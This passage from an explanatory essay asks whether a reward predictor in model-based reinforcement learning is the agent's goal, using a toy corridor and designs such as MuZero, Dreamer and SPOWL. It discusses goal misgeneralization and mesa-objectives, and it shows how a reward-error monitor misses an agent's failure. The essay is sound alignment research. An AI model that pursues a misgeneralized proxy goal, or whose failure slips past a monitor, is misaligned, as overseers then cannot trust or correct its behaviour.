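# Is a learned reward predictor an agent's goal? How to tell in model-based reinforcement learning

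## The parts of a model-based agent and three meanings of “objective”

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives from its environment. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict which situation will follow an action and, usually, how much reward will come with it. The component that predicts the reward is the reward predictor, often called the reward head. Designers train it like any other predictor, by comparing its output with the reward that actually arrived and adjusting it to reduce the difference.

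Whether that component is the agent's goal is disputed, and there is a decent case each way. Forecasting rainfall does not make a program aim at rain, and by the same reasoning a reward forecast is just more information about the world. But some agents choose actions by simulating several options and taking the one with the highest forecast reward. In those agents, changing the forecast changes the action, which is roughly what one would expect of a goal.

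*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a forecast can come to guide an agent's choices. Its agents write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best, and a single run can take hours. Lee, Yang and colleagues trained a model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores to output the probability that one program of a pair would beat the other. On 12,438 further pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time. ForeCritic then replaced most of the runs. The search keeps whichever program it rates highest, and the agent executes only the one it will submit. ForeCritic forecasts a winner rather than an amount of reward, but it plays the same role as a reward predictor because it was trained to fit past outcomes and its output now determines which program the search keeps.

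Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that an agent which plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but generally not to “maximize the reward signal”. He reasons that the agent cannot check what the true reward rule would give in hypothetical situations, so it plans with what it has learned from the rewards it has observed. Other writers hold a broader position, the reinforcement view, on which reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become what the agent pursues. Researchers in the field usually describe reward as the goal. For example, Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, characterises the goal of an agent as “maximizing the total expected future reward”. Some of this is a real disagreement about how agents work, but a good part of it comes from using “goal” and “objective”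 for several different things. Distinguishing them requires first describing the parts of the agent.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a wall at each end. It starts in cell 4 and moves one cell left or right at each step. One cell holds a coin. Stepping onto the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward.

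The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, here the agent's cell and the coin's cell. The action is the move, left or right. The reward function is the rule the designers fixed (1 for the coin, 0 otherwise), and the observed reward is the number the agent's training process receives at a given step. This distinction matters because the rule covers every possible corridor, while observed rewards come only from corridors the agent has walked.

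An agent that plans more than one step ahead needs a way to add up rewards over time. The usual sum is the discounted return, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write as

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. With a discount of 0.9, a reward received at step $n$ is multiplied by $0.9^{n-1}$. During training the coin always lies in cell 9, against the right wall and five steps from the start, so the best possible return is $0.9^4$, or about 0.656.

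### The four learned parts

A model-based agent can have up to four components learned from experience. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, it predicts that moving left from cell 4 leads to cell 3. The reward predictor outputs the reward expected for a state, or for a state and an action. The value predictor estimates the total future reward from a state onwards. In the training corridor, a good value predictor gives cell 4 a value of 0.656, even though cell 4 has no reward. The policy maps states directly to actions or to probabilities of actions. Byrnes gives a practical reason for having both a reward predictor and a value predictor. If the estimated value drops suddenly during a simulated sequence, the agent needs the reward predictor to tell whether a reward has just come in or the value estimates are inconsistent.

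Training a reward predictor is a regression problem, meaning that the learner fits a function to pairs of inputs and numbers. Over $N$ recorded steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the predictor $\hat r_\theta$ so as to lower the average squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(\hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t) - r_t\big)^2$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the observed reward. In practice this term sits next to the loss for the dynamics model. *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2021) has the two written out as one sum, a squared error for the reward plus a term that penalises the model for giving the actual next state a low probability. Moerland and colleagues treat the reward function as technically part of the model, and usually the easier part, since it adds only one number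 to the output. The loss contains no term for what the agent will do with the forecast. That is the strongest thing to be said for calling the reward predictor a mere prediction, and it holds for every agent that has one, including those that act on it directly.

Model-free agents learn a policy or a value estimate directly from experience, without estimating how states follow one another or how the environment assigns rewards. Moerland and colleagues note that an agent with a model can examine any state and action in any order and return to the same state repeatedly, while an agent without one must continue from wherever its last action took it.

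Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) mention two standard uses of a model in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. In planning, the agent simulates several courses of action, compares their scores and acts on the best. In imagined training, the learning algorithm improves a policy on sequences that the model generates, so the agent needs fewer steps in the real environment. Zhang and colleagues also observe that a known model of the environment does not by itself specify how to act, and their experiments illustrate this. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various test environments, including the reward function, and had it write control programs. They report that these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. In that set-up, the coding agent reads and reasons about the reward rule as it does the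 rules of movement. The reward rule becomes a basis for action only because the instructions ask for a program that scores well.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is. Its own definition covers only how physical states change and doesn't mention reward. Yang's definition has three parts: learned dynamics, learned rewards and a learned distribution of tasks. Research on game-playing and control agents mostly includes reward, as Yang does. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) lists a reward predictor alongside the parts that encode observations and predict the next state. In this wider usage, the world model is the dynamics model together with the agent's other learned predictions about the environment, usually including reward. Classifying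 the reward predictor this way doesn't settle whether it is a belief or a goal.

### The coin moves

Now give the corridor agent a very simple reward predictor. It looks at the cell a step leads to and checks two features: whether the coin is there, and whether the right wall is there (that is, whether the cell is number 9). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

$$\hat r = w \cdot [\text{coin here}] + (1-w)\cdot[\text{right wall here}]$$

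In training the coin is always in cell 9, so the two features switch on and off together. The forecast is $w + (1-w) = 1$ at cell 9 and 0 everywhere else, which matches the reward exactly. The regression loss is therefore zero whether the predictor responds only to coins ($w=1$), only to the wall ($w=0$), or to any mixture of the two. More training in the same corridor cannot help, since there is no error left to learn from.

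At test the designers move the coin to cell 1. This is off-distribution: the agent meets a situation unlike any in its training. Suppose that its dynamics model is perfect and that it acts by planning. It compares two plans, walking left and walking right, and a plan ends at the first of the coin or the wall that it reaches. Walking left reaches the coin after three steps, where the predictor outputs $w$. Walking right reaches the wall after five steps, where the predictor outputs $1-w$. The scores are

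$$\text{left: } 0.9^2\, w = 0.81\,w \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 0.9^4\,(1-w) \approx 0.656\,(1-w)$$

The two are equal at $w = 0.656/1.466$, or about 0.45. The agent goes left and gets the coin if $w$ is above this value, and walks to the right wall and gets nothing if $w$ is below it. The second case is a small example of what the AI safety literature calls goal misgeneralization.

| $w$ | Forecast at the coin (true reward 1) | Forecast at the right wall (true reward 0) | Score, left | Score, right | Choice |
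|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.810 | 0 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.328 | left |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.324 | 0.394 | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.656 | right |

In the row for $w = 0.5$, the predictor is wrong by half a point at both cells that matter, but the agent still does the right thing because the coin happens to be nearer than the wall and the discount favours the shorter walk. Ordinary gradient descent produces this value when both weights start at zero, since they receive identical updates and end at one half each.

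Roboticists care about accurate reward forecasts because, according to *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they let a planner rank its actions correctly. But a planner can also rank its actions correctly with inaccurate forecasts, as the test corridor shows. Lee and colleagues prove that if every option's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the top-scoring option is the best one whenever the best option's true value exceeds the next by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the corridor, the true values are 0.81 for left and 0 for right. The larger error is always the one on the left plan, $0.81(1-w)$, and twice that is smaller than 0.81 only when $w$ is above 0.5. When $w$ is between 0.45 and 0.5, the agent still chooses correctly even though the guarantee doesn't apply, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of a good predictor.

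### Three senses of “objective”

Ask what this agent's objective is and there are three answers, all of them reasonable.

The training objective is the quantity that the designers' learning algorithm optimizes when it adjusts the agent. For the corridor planner, this is only the error in predicting rewards and next states, so no training step directly raises its return. In many other agents, the algorithm does adjust a policy towards higher return, which is why people so often say that the training objective in reinforcement learning is reward.

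The decision objective is the quantity the agent maximises when choosing actions. For the corridor planner, it is the discounted sum of *predicted* reward. With $w=0.5$, the right wall counts exactly as much as the coin in that sum.

The attributed goal is the one that best describes the agent's behaviour, regardless of its internal workings. Someone who watched the $w=0.5$ agent in training and then saw it turn left for the coin at test would say its goal is to collect the coin.

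The same agent has low prediction error as its training objective, an equal mixture of coin and wall as its decision objective, and the coin as its attributed goal. Only the attributed goal matches what the designers wanted, and it depends on where the agent starts. If the agent starts in cell 6 with the coin still in cell 1, the coin is five steps away and the wall three. Left now scores 0.328 and right 0.405, so the agent heads for the wall. The observer has to revise the description to something like “reach the nearer of the coin and the right wall”, even though the decision objective is the same for both starts.

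*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which shaped much of the later discussion, makes a similar division. It distinguishes the base objective, which the learning algorithm uses to select among possible systems, the mesa-objective, which a learned system uses in its own search, and the behavioral objective, which the system appears to optimise. Its toy example resembles the corridor. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so “reach a door” and “reach something red” earn identical reward until someone paints the doors blue. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with search that arises inside a network without anyone intending it. In the corridor planner, the programmers wrote the search themselves, and training supplied only the numbers that the search compares. It is therefore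 clear that the agent optimises something, but not what the numbers have come to track.

Another weakness of attributed goals is that they can be trivial. Hubinger and colleagues concede that any system has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, even a bottle cap, whose behaviour is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. That seems too strong for an agent whose planning code we can read, but it is about right for an observer who has seen the corridor agent only in training, where “coin” and “right wall” describe its behaviour equally well.

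An agent can also have no decision objective. For example, an agent could have the same reward predictor with the same $w$ but no planner, and use the forecasts only to train a policy on imagined sequences. At test time, that policy maps the state directly to a move and need not compare any scores. The predictor's weights are identical with and without the planner, so inspecting the predictor alone cannot show whether the agent uses its output to choose moves at test time.

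## Finding out what uses the reward predictor's output

Inspecting a reward predictor can't show whether anything uses its output, so the first step in judging a particular agent is to trace where the predicted reward goes. This means finding the predicted reward in the agent's equations or code and listing every other computation that takes it as an input. Separate lists for training and deployment are useful because the two often differ. The work is tedious, but for the best-known designs the published equations are enough.

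### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers that need not resemble the screen or the board. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward, so the dynamics model and the reward predictor are a single network. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

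The learning algorithm trains all three together. For a recorded step $t$, it runs the next $K=5$ recorded actions through the model and adds up the errors:

$$\text{loss}_t=c\,\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_k,\boldsymbol{\pi}_k)+\ell_{\text{value}}(v_k,z_k)+\ell_{\text{reward}}(\hat r_k,r_k)\Big]$$

Each $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its target. The observed reward $k$ steps ahead is $r_k$, and $\hat r_k$ is the prediction of it. The value $v_k$ is trained toward the target $z_k$, and the policy $\mathbf{p}_k$ learns to match $\boldsymbol{\pi}_k$, the move probabilities that a search produced at that step. The first term discourages large network weights. In Atari the reward loss is a cross-entropy instead of a squared error. Each target is split into weights on the two nearest whole numbers (3.7 becomes 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4), and the network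 learns to output those weights. This is still regression for present purposes, and several of the later designs use a similar method.

To choose a move, the agent runs a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows a path of hypothetical actions until it reaches one that the search has not tried. There the model computes the predicted reward for the new step and a value for the state it leads to, the leaf. The search then goes back along the path and gives each step $k$ the score

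$$G^k=\hat r_{k+1}+\gamma\,\hat r_{k+2}+\dots+\gamma^{\,l-k-1}\,\hat r_{l}+\gamma^{\,l-k}\,v^l$$

where $l$ is the length of the path. The sum collects the predicted rewards between step $k$ and the leaf, and the last term stands in for everything beyond the leaf. For each action, the search keeps the average score of the simulations that passed through it. The next simulation follows the actions with the highest average plus a bonus, which is larger for actions the policy favours and shrinks as the search revisits them. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in the board games, the agent samples its move according to how often the search tried each one.

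How much of this score is predicted reward depends on how far the search looks ahead. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 4, the coin has been moved to cell 1, and the search looks three steps ahead. The value predictor was trained with the coin always in cell 9, and we can assume its output depends only on the agent's cell. Walking left gives predicted rewards of 0, 0 and $w$, for a score of $0.81w$ if the simulation stops at the coin. (MuZero's own search can continue past the end of an episode, so the network has to learn that no more reward follows.) Walking right gives three predicted rewards of 0 and then the value of cell 7, which is 0.9 because in training the reward was two steps away. The score is $0.9^3 \times 0.9$, or about 0.656.

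The agent therefore goes left only if $w$ is above 0.81, whereas the planner that searched all the way to the wall went left once $w$ was above 0.45. With the same reward predictor and $w=0.5$, the longer search takes the agent to the coin and the shorter one takes it to the wall. The short search never uses the forecast for the wall, because the score for walking right comes entirely from the value predictor.

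Predicted reward also affects MuZero's training targets, because both depend on searches that use it. The policy learns to match the search's move probabilities. In Atari, the value target adds ten steps of observed reward to a value that a later search computed. The Atari agent's search therefore uses the predictor's output both in training and at deployment. Writers disagree about whether this makes the search score the agent's goal, but the code shows that the score helps pick the move.

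MuZero plans with predicted reward in Ms. Pac-Man, but not in Go, chess or shogi. In the board games, no reward arrives before the final result, so Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward term from the loss and train the value predictor to forecast the result directly. With a discount of 1 and no rewards along the way, $G^k$ reduces to the leaf's value.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained Atari agent played well even with a single search simulation, which amounts to taking moves straight from the policy. Scores rose slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. With one simulation, the agent has the same weights and reward predictor as it does with more, but it doesn't use the predicted reward to choose a move.

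### AlphaZero has no reward predictor

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, plays the same three board games but does have the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave its network only two outputs, move probabilities and a value, and trained it with the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

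At the end of each game, the rules assign the result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. AlphaZero's network does not predict the reward of a single step. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search runs on a perfect simulator of the game. When a simulation reaches a finished position, the search stops there and uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

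AlphaZero therefore has a decision objective without having a reward predictor. Its search favours moves with a high average value over the simulated positions, and those values estimate the expected result of the game. The first term of the loss trains this value estimate with an ordinary squared error, the same as for a reward predictor. If being trained by regression meant that a component couldn't be part of what an agent pursues, that would also exclude AlphaZero's value estimate, which largely determines its moves.

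Giving an agent the true reward rule helps only within the range of its search. Suppose the corridor agent plans three steps ahead using the designers' rule in place of the reward predictor. With the coin in cell 1, walking left scores 0.81 and walking right scores 0.656, so the agent gets the coin, and there is no $w$ that could be wrong. If the coin is in cell 0 instead, the search stops at cell 1, whose value from training is $0.9^7$, or about 0.478. Walking left then scores 0.349 and walking right still scores 0.656, so even with a perfect reward rule the agent walks to the wall.

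### The Dreamer agents

The Dreamer agents instead use predicted reward during imagined training, then act with the resulting policy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* and ran it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft.

DreamerV3's world model learns from recorded experience. One part of its loss covers prediction:

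$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t)$$

The model uses its internal state, the pair $z_t, h_t$, to reconstruct the input $x_t$ and to predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), which builds on DreamerV3, the reconstruction forces all the information about the input to pass through that internal state. Reward prediction is one of three terms in the loss, which treats it the same way as image prediction.

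The policy trains on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. Each one starts from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts what follows, and the reward predictor supplies a reward for the step. The learning algorithm then works backwards along the sequence to compute a λ-return for each step:

$$R_t=\hat r_t+\gamma c_t\big[\,v_t+\lambda\,(R_{t+1}-v_t)\,\big]$$

In this formula $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the value predictor's estimate, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At the final step the return is the value estimate. At $\lambda=1$ the return adds up all the predicted rewards to the end of the sequence and uses a value estimate only at the last step. At $\lambda=0$ it uses one predicted reward and then the value estimate. Early in training, a corridor agent's value predictor still outputs 0 everywhere. If the agent is two steps from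 the coin, the step onto the coin has a return of 1 and the step before it has a return of $0.9\lambda$. The earlier step's return rises to 0.9 as the value predictor learns that the cell beside the coin is worth 1.

The value predictor learns to forecast these returns. The policy loss raises the probability of an action when its return exceeds the value estimate and lowers it when the return falls short. Predicted reward is thus part of the policy's training objective. Hafner and colleagues noticed that an untrained reward predictor could delay learning by outputting large random rewards, so they initialized its final-layer weights to zero. Observed rewards have a smaller influence on the policy. The value predictor has a second loss, with a lower weight, that uses observed rewards from recorded sequences and is meant for environments where reward is hard to predict.

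DreamerV3 acts in the real environment by sampling from its policy “without lookahead planning”, so it doesn't need the reward predictor to choose an action. Deleting the predictor after training wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

In the corridor, every imagined sequence starts from a recorded state, in which the coin is in cell 9, and the forecast is exact for any $w$ when the coin is there. The policy therefore receives the same training whether its reward predictor responds to coins, to walls or to both. Nothing in this training favours “go towards the coin” over the simpler “go right”. If the policy has learned to go right, it walks to the wall when the coin moves, even with $w=1$, whereas a planner with $w=1$ turns left and gets the coin.

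Dreamer 4 separates the reward predictor from the rest of the world model more sharply. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, with no access to the game during training. In the first of three phases, the model learns to predict video from past frames and, where available, the player's actions. It has no reward predictor at this stage. The second phase adds a reward head and a policy head and trains both on the recordings with the loss

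$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln\big[\,p(r_{t+n}\mid h_t)\;p(a_{t+n}\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

so that from the internal state $h_t$ the heads predict the player's actions $a$ and the rewards $r$, up to eight steps ahead. The policy head at this point is an imitator. In the third phase, the designers freeze the main network and improve the policy on imagined sequences, which the reward head scores, “to maximize the learned reward model”. The λ-return is the one DreamerV3 uses, but the policy update depends only on whether the return beats the value estimate and ignores by how much. A reward head that doubled every reward would give the same update once the value predictor had adjusted. A separate penalty keeps the policy near the imitator from phase two.

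The reward head also takes a task as an input. Its designers labelled 20 tasks in the recordings, each with a reward of 1 or 0, so a single head gives 20 forecasts for the same scene, one per task. Hafner and colleagues block the connections that would carry task information to the video predictions, to stop the model from predicting that the world will change to suit the current task. At evaluation, a fixed sequence of task prompts leads the policy through the intermediate steps towards a diamond, and the policy head picks the mouse and keyboard actions. At that point, the designers can redirect the agent by changing the prompt, but changing the reward head would not affect its actions.

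Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Hafner and colleagues report that after the third phase the agent succeeded more often and faster than the imitator, so the reward head affected the final behaviour, but only through training.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put limits on how far errors in the reward predictor can mislead this kind of training. Let $J(\pi,\mathcal{M})$ be the return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal{M}})$ its return in the learned model, with predicted rewards. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove

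$$\big|J(\pi,\mathcal{M})-J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal{M}})\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors of the reward predictor and the dynamics model, and $C$ depends on how sharply the reward, the dynamics and the policy change between nearby states. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the first term multiplies the reward error by about 333. In practice the bound is very loose. It held in all 525 of their test configurations, but in the median case the actual gap was about 65 times smaller than the bound allowed. In the corridor it is no use at all. If the coin can be anywhere and $w$ is 0.5, the largest reward error is 0.5, and the bound allows a gap of 5 in an environment where no return exceeds 1.

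Timor and colleagues also distinguish random error from systematic error. Noise that averages to zero makes the policy's updates more variable but doesn't change their average, so using more imagined sequences can correct for it. If the reward predictor's errors are consistent and depend on the agent's actions, they push the policy in the wrong direction, and using more sequences doesn't correct them.

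### Forecasts with other uses

In some agents, no other component uses the reward predictor's forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) describes a model-free agent that also learns to predict, from a few consecutive frames, the reward in the next one. This trains the network to represent whatever precedes reward, and the policy shares those features. The paper specifies that the predictor is “not used for anything other than shaping the features of the agent”. Its designers could therefore over-represent rewarding moments in the predictor's training data, which would have distorted the forecasts of a planner. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists reward prediction among such auxiliary tasks and describes it as especially useful where rewards are frequent. DreamerV3's reward predictor also shapes features,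 though its designers found that reconstructing the input contributed more.

A predictor can supply both features and part of the training objective. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, trained one on environments with a single goal state. They used its internal features to preprocess images for standard model-free agents. They also used its forecasts to shape the reward during policy training, which puts the forecasts into the training objective, as in Dreamer. Both uses improved learning.

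Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, found a use for DreamerV3's reward predictor at deployment that has nothing to do with choosing actions. They note that designers usually discard the world model after training. They kept it running alongside the policy, had it predict the next 16 steps, and compared the predictions with what happened:

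$$e_{\text{rew}_t}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\hat r_{t+i}-r_{t+i}\big|,\qquad n=16$$

Domberg and Schildbach computed a similar error for the observations. A large error suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, and it could trigger an emergency stop. When they raised gravity by 50% in a simulated walking task, the walker fell repeatedly and the reward error clearly increased. The reward error also rose sharply when they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow. A sudden blow to a quadcopter raised it slightly in simulation, but a blow from a broomstick lowered it slightly in reality. They attribute this to how the quadcopter task gives reward, and add that the method can detect abnormal situations but not interpret them.

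In this set-up, the size of the forecast doesn't matter to the agent, only its mismatch with the observed reward. Suppose the policy walks to the right wall of the corridor after the coin has moved. The observed reward there is 0 and the forecast is $1-w$. With $w=0$, the reward error at that step is 1, and the monitor can detect it. With $w=1$, the forecast is correct and the error is 0, so the reward monitor does not detect the agent's failure. The observation error might still reveal that the coin has moved.

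SPOWL provides the cleanest comparison, because it contains two predictors that learn in the same way and do opposite things. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, designed it for simulated robots that must complete a task while avoiding hazards. At each step the environment returns a reward and also a cost, which is a penalty for unsafe behaviour. SPOWL trains a reward predictor and a group of cost predictors, all with a cross-entropy loss on the observed number. Its planner then scores every candidate sequence of $H$ steps twice:

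$$J=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i\hat r_{t+i}+\gamma^H\hat Q,\qquad J_c=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^i\hat c_{t+i}+\gamma_c^H\hat Q^c$$

Here $\hat r$ is predicted reward, $\hat c$ is the highest cost that any predictor in the group forecasts, and $\hat Q$ and $\hat Q^c$ are the predicted reward and cost beyond the horizon. The two scores have the same form as MuZero's. The planner averages both over sequences drawn from the agent's policy and keeps only candidates whose $J$ is at least the average and whose $J_c$ is at most the average. If too many remain, it takes those with the highest $J$. Finally, the agent compares the plan's first action with the policy's own action, and executes the planned one only if the value predictors predict no less reward and no more cost for it.

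With a hazard in cell 2 of the corridor, between the agent and the moved coin, and $w=1$, walking left has the higher predicted reward, 0.81 against 0. But if the policy always walks right, its sequences have an average cost of 0, so the planner rejects the left plan because of its predicted cost, and the agent walks to the wall. If a programmer swapped $J$ and $J_c$ in both the planner and the final check, the agent would pick costly sequences with little reward, but neither predictor's loss would change.

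SPOWL also differs from Dreamer in how it uses predicted reward during training. It trains its value predictors on observed rewards, and its policy on those value predictors, so the reward predictor's output doesn't enter the policy's loss directly. The planner uses that output to choose actions, including when it gathers the experience that SPOWL learns from.

The most recent case has no model of the environment. Lee and colleagues' ForeCritic predicts which of two machine-learning programs will score higher, and they call it a World Reward Model. It learns with a cross-entropy loss, and no agent acts on its output during training. Afterwards, how a search uses the output depends on the agent. In AIDE, the log-odds that a new program beats the current best are part of the score used to pick which program to improve next. ML-Master runs a tree search much like MuZero's and passes the probability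 of winning back up the tree as the reward.

In tests, using ForeCritic in place of most runs made three agents between 4.4 and 7.5 times faster. Two kept their average scores within 0.01 of the original, and the third rose from 0.527 to 0.607. A fast selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the final scores of all three. The agents treat forecasts as measurements, so they do not detect errors until they run a program.

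Lee and colleagues give an example in which their target differs from expected reward. One program always scores 0.6. Another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second is more likely to win, so a perfect World Reward Model of this kind would select it, although its expected score is only about 0.31. A model trained to predict the score itself would select the first. The training target therefore affects which program the search selects, but only because the search uses the model's output to choose.

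### Same training, different uses

All the learned predictors in the table below fit recorded outcomes, and most fit the observed reward itself, but agents use their forecasts in very different ways. The predictors inside MuZero's Atari search and SPOWL's planner learned in the same way as the one that only shapes features, so regression training alone can't settle whether a reward predictor is an objective or just a forecast.

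Predicted reward is part of the decision objective only if it reaches the step that selects the action and that step favours larger values. The anomaly monitor and the limit on cost both use the predictor's output at deployment without meeting this condition. The table treats MuZero's two kinds of game and SPOWL's two predictors separately because the answer differs within each pair.

| Design | What the predictor learns to match | What uses its output in training | What uses its output at deployment |
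|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | Observed reward | Tree search, which produces the policy targets and part of the value targets | Tree search, as part of the score to maximise; nothing if run on the policy alone |
| MuZero, board games | No reward loss; the value predictor forecasts the result | – | – |
| AlphaZero | No reward predictor; the rules give the result | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | Observed reward | Returns that train the policy and value predictor | Nothing |
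| Dreamer 4 | Task rewards labelled in recordings, from phase two | Returns that train the policy and value heads in phase three | Nothing |
| Auxiliary reward prediction (2016) | Reward in the next frame | Nothing; learning it shapes shared features | Nothing |
| DreamerV3 with anomaly monitor | Observed reward | As in DreamerV3 | A monitor that compares forecast with observation |
| SPOWL, reward predictor | Observed reward | Planner, while gathering experience | Planner, as part of the score to maximise |
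| SPOWL, cost predictors | Observed cost | Planner, while gathering experience | Planner, as a limit on which plans it accepts |
| ForeCritic | Which program won when run | Nothing | Search, to choose which programs to develop and submit |

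## What reward does to a policy during training

The Dreamer agents use predicted reward only to train a policy, which then chooses actions without it. Whether that policy still pursues reward depends on what a training update changes inside it. On the reinforcement view, the update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The best-known statement of this view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher.

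Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal “intrinsically and primarily”. He also thinks reward is better understood as a signal that changes the network than as a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. He suggests calling it a “cognition-updater” to avoid the pleasant associations of the word “reward”.

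The prediction depends on his definition of a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally or doing any search, so the prediction concerns the attributed goal. To test the corridor agent, the designers would have to give no reward for the coin and a reward of 1 for some empty cell. The agent never faces that choice in training, because the coin and the reward always arrive together.

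### One update of a two-action policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly. Lecture slides from MIT write their training objective as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi_\theta\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Reward is plainly in there. What matters for Turner's argument is how it reaches the parameters.

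Let $\tau$ be a whole episode, $R(\tau)$ its discounted return and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability under the policy. The objective is then $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Changing $\theta$ changes how probable each episode is, but the return of a given episode stays the same. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\ln p$,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\ln p_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

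The second step works because an episode's probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, runs an episode and applies

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$. The sum is the direction that makes the actions just taken more probable, and the return only scales it. Doubling the return has the same effect on this update as doubling the learning rate. The policy itself never has to receive the reward as an input.

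Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 8, one step from the coin, and the episode lasts one step. The policy has two adjustable preferences, $h_L$ and $h_R$, and goes right with probability $e^{h_R}/(e^{h_L}+e^{h_R})$. Both preferences start at 0, so this probability is 0.5. If the agent goes right, the derivative of $\ln\pi(\text{right})$ is 0.5 with respect to $h_R$ and −0.5 with respect to $h_L$. With $\alpha=1$ and a reward of 1, $h_R$ rises to 0.5 and $h_L$ falls to −0.5, which raises the probability of going right to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.731. If the agent goes left instead, the reward is 0 and the preferences don't change.

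The update contains no record of why the agent went right. To see what follows, split its preference for right over left into two parts:

$$d=u\,c+v,\qquad \pi(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

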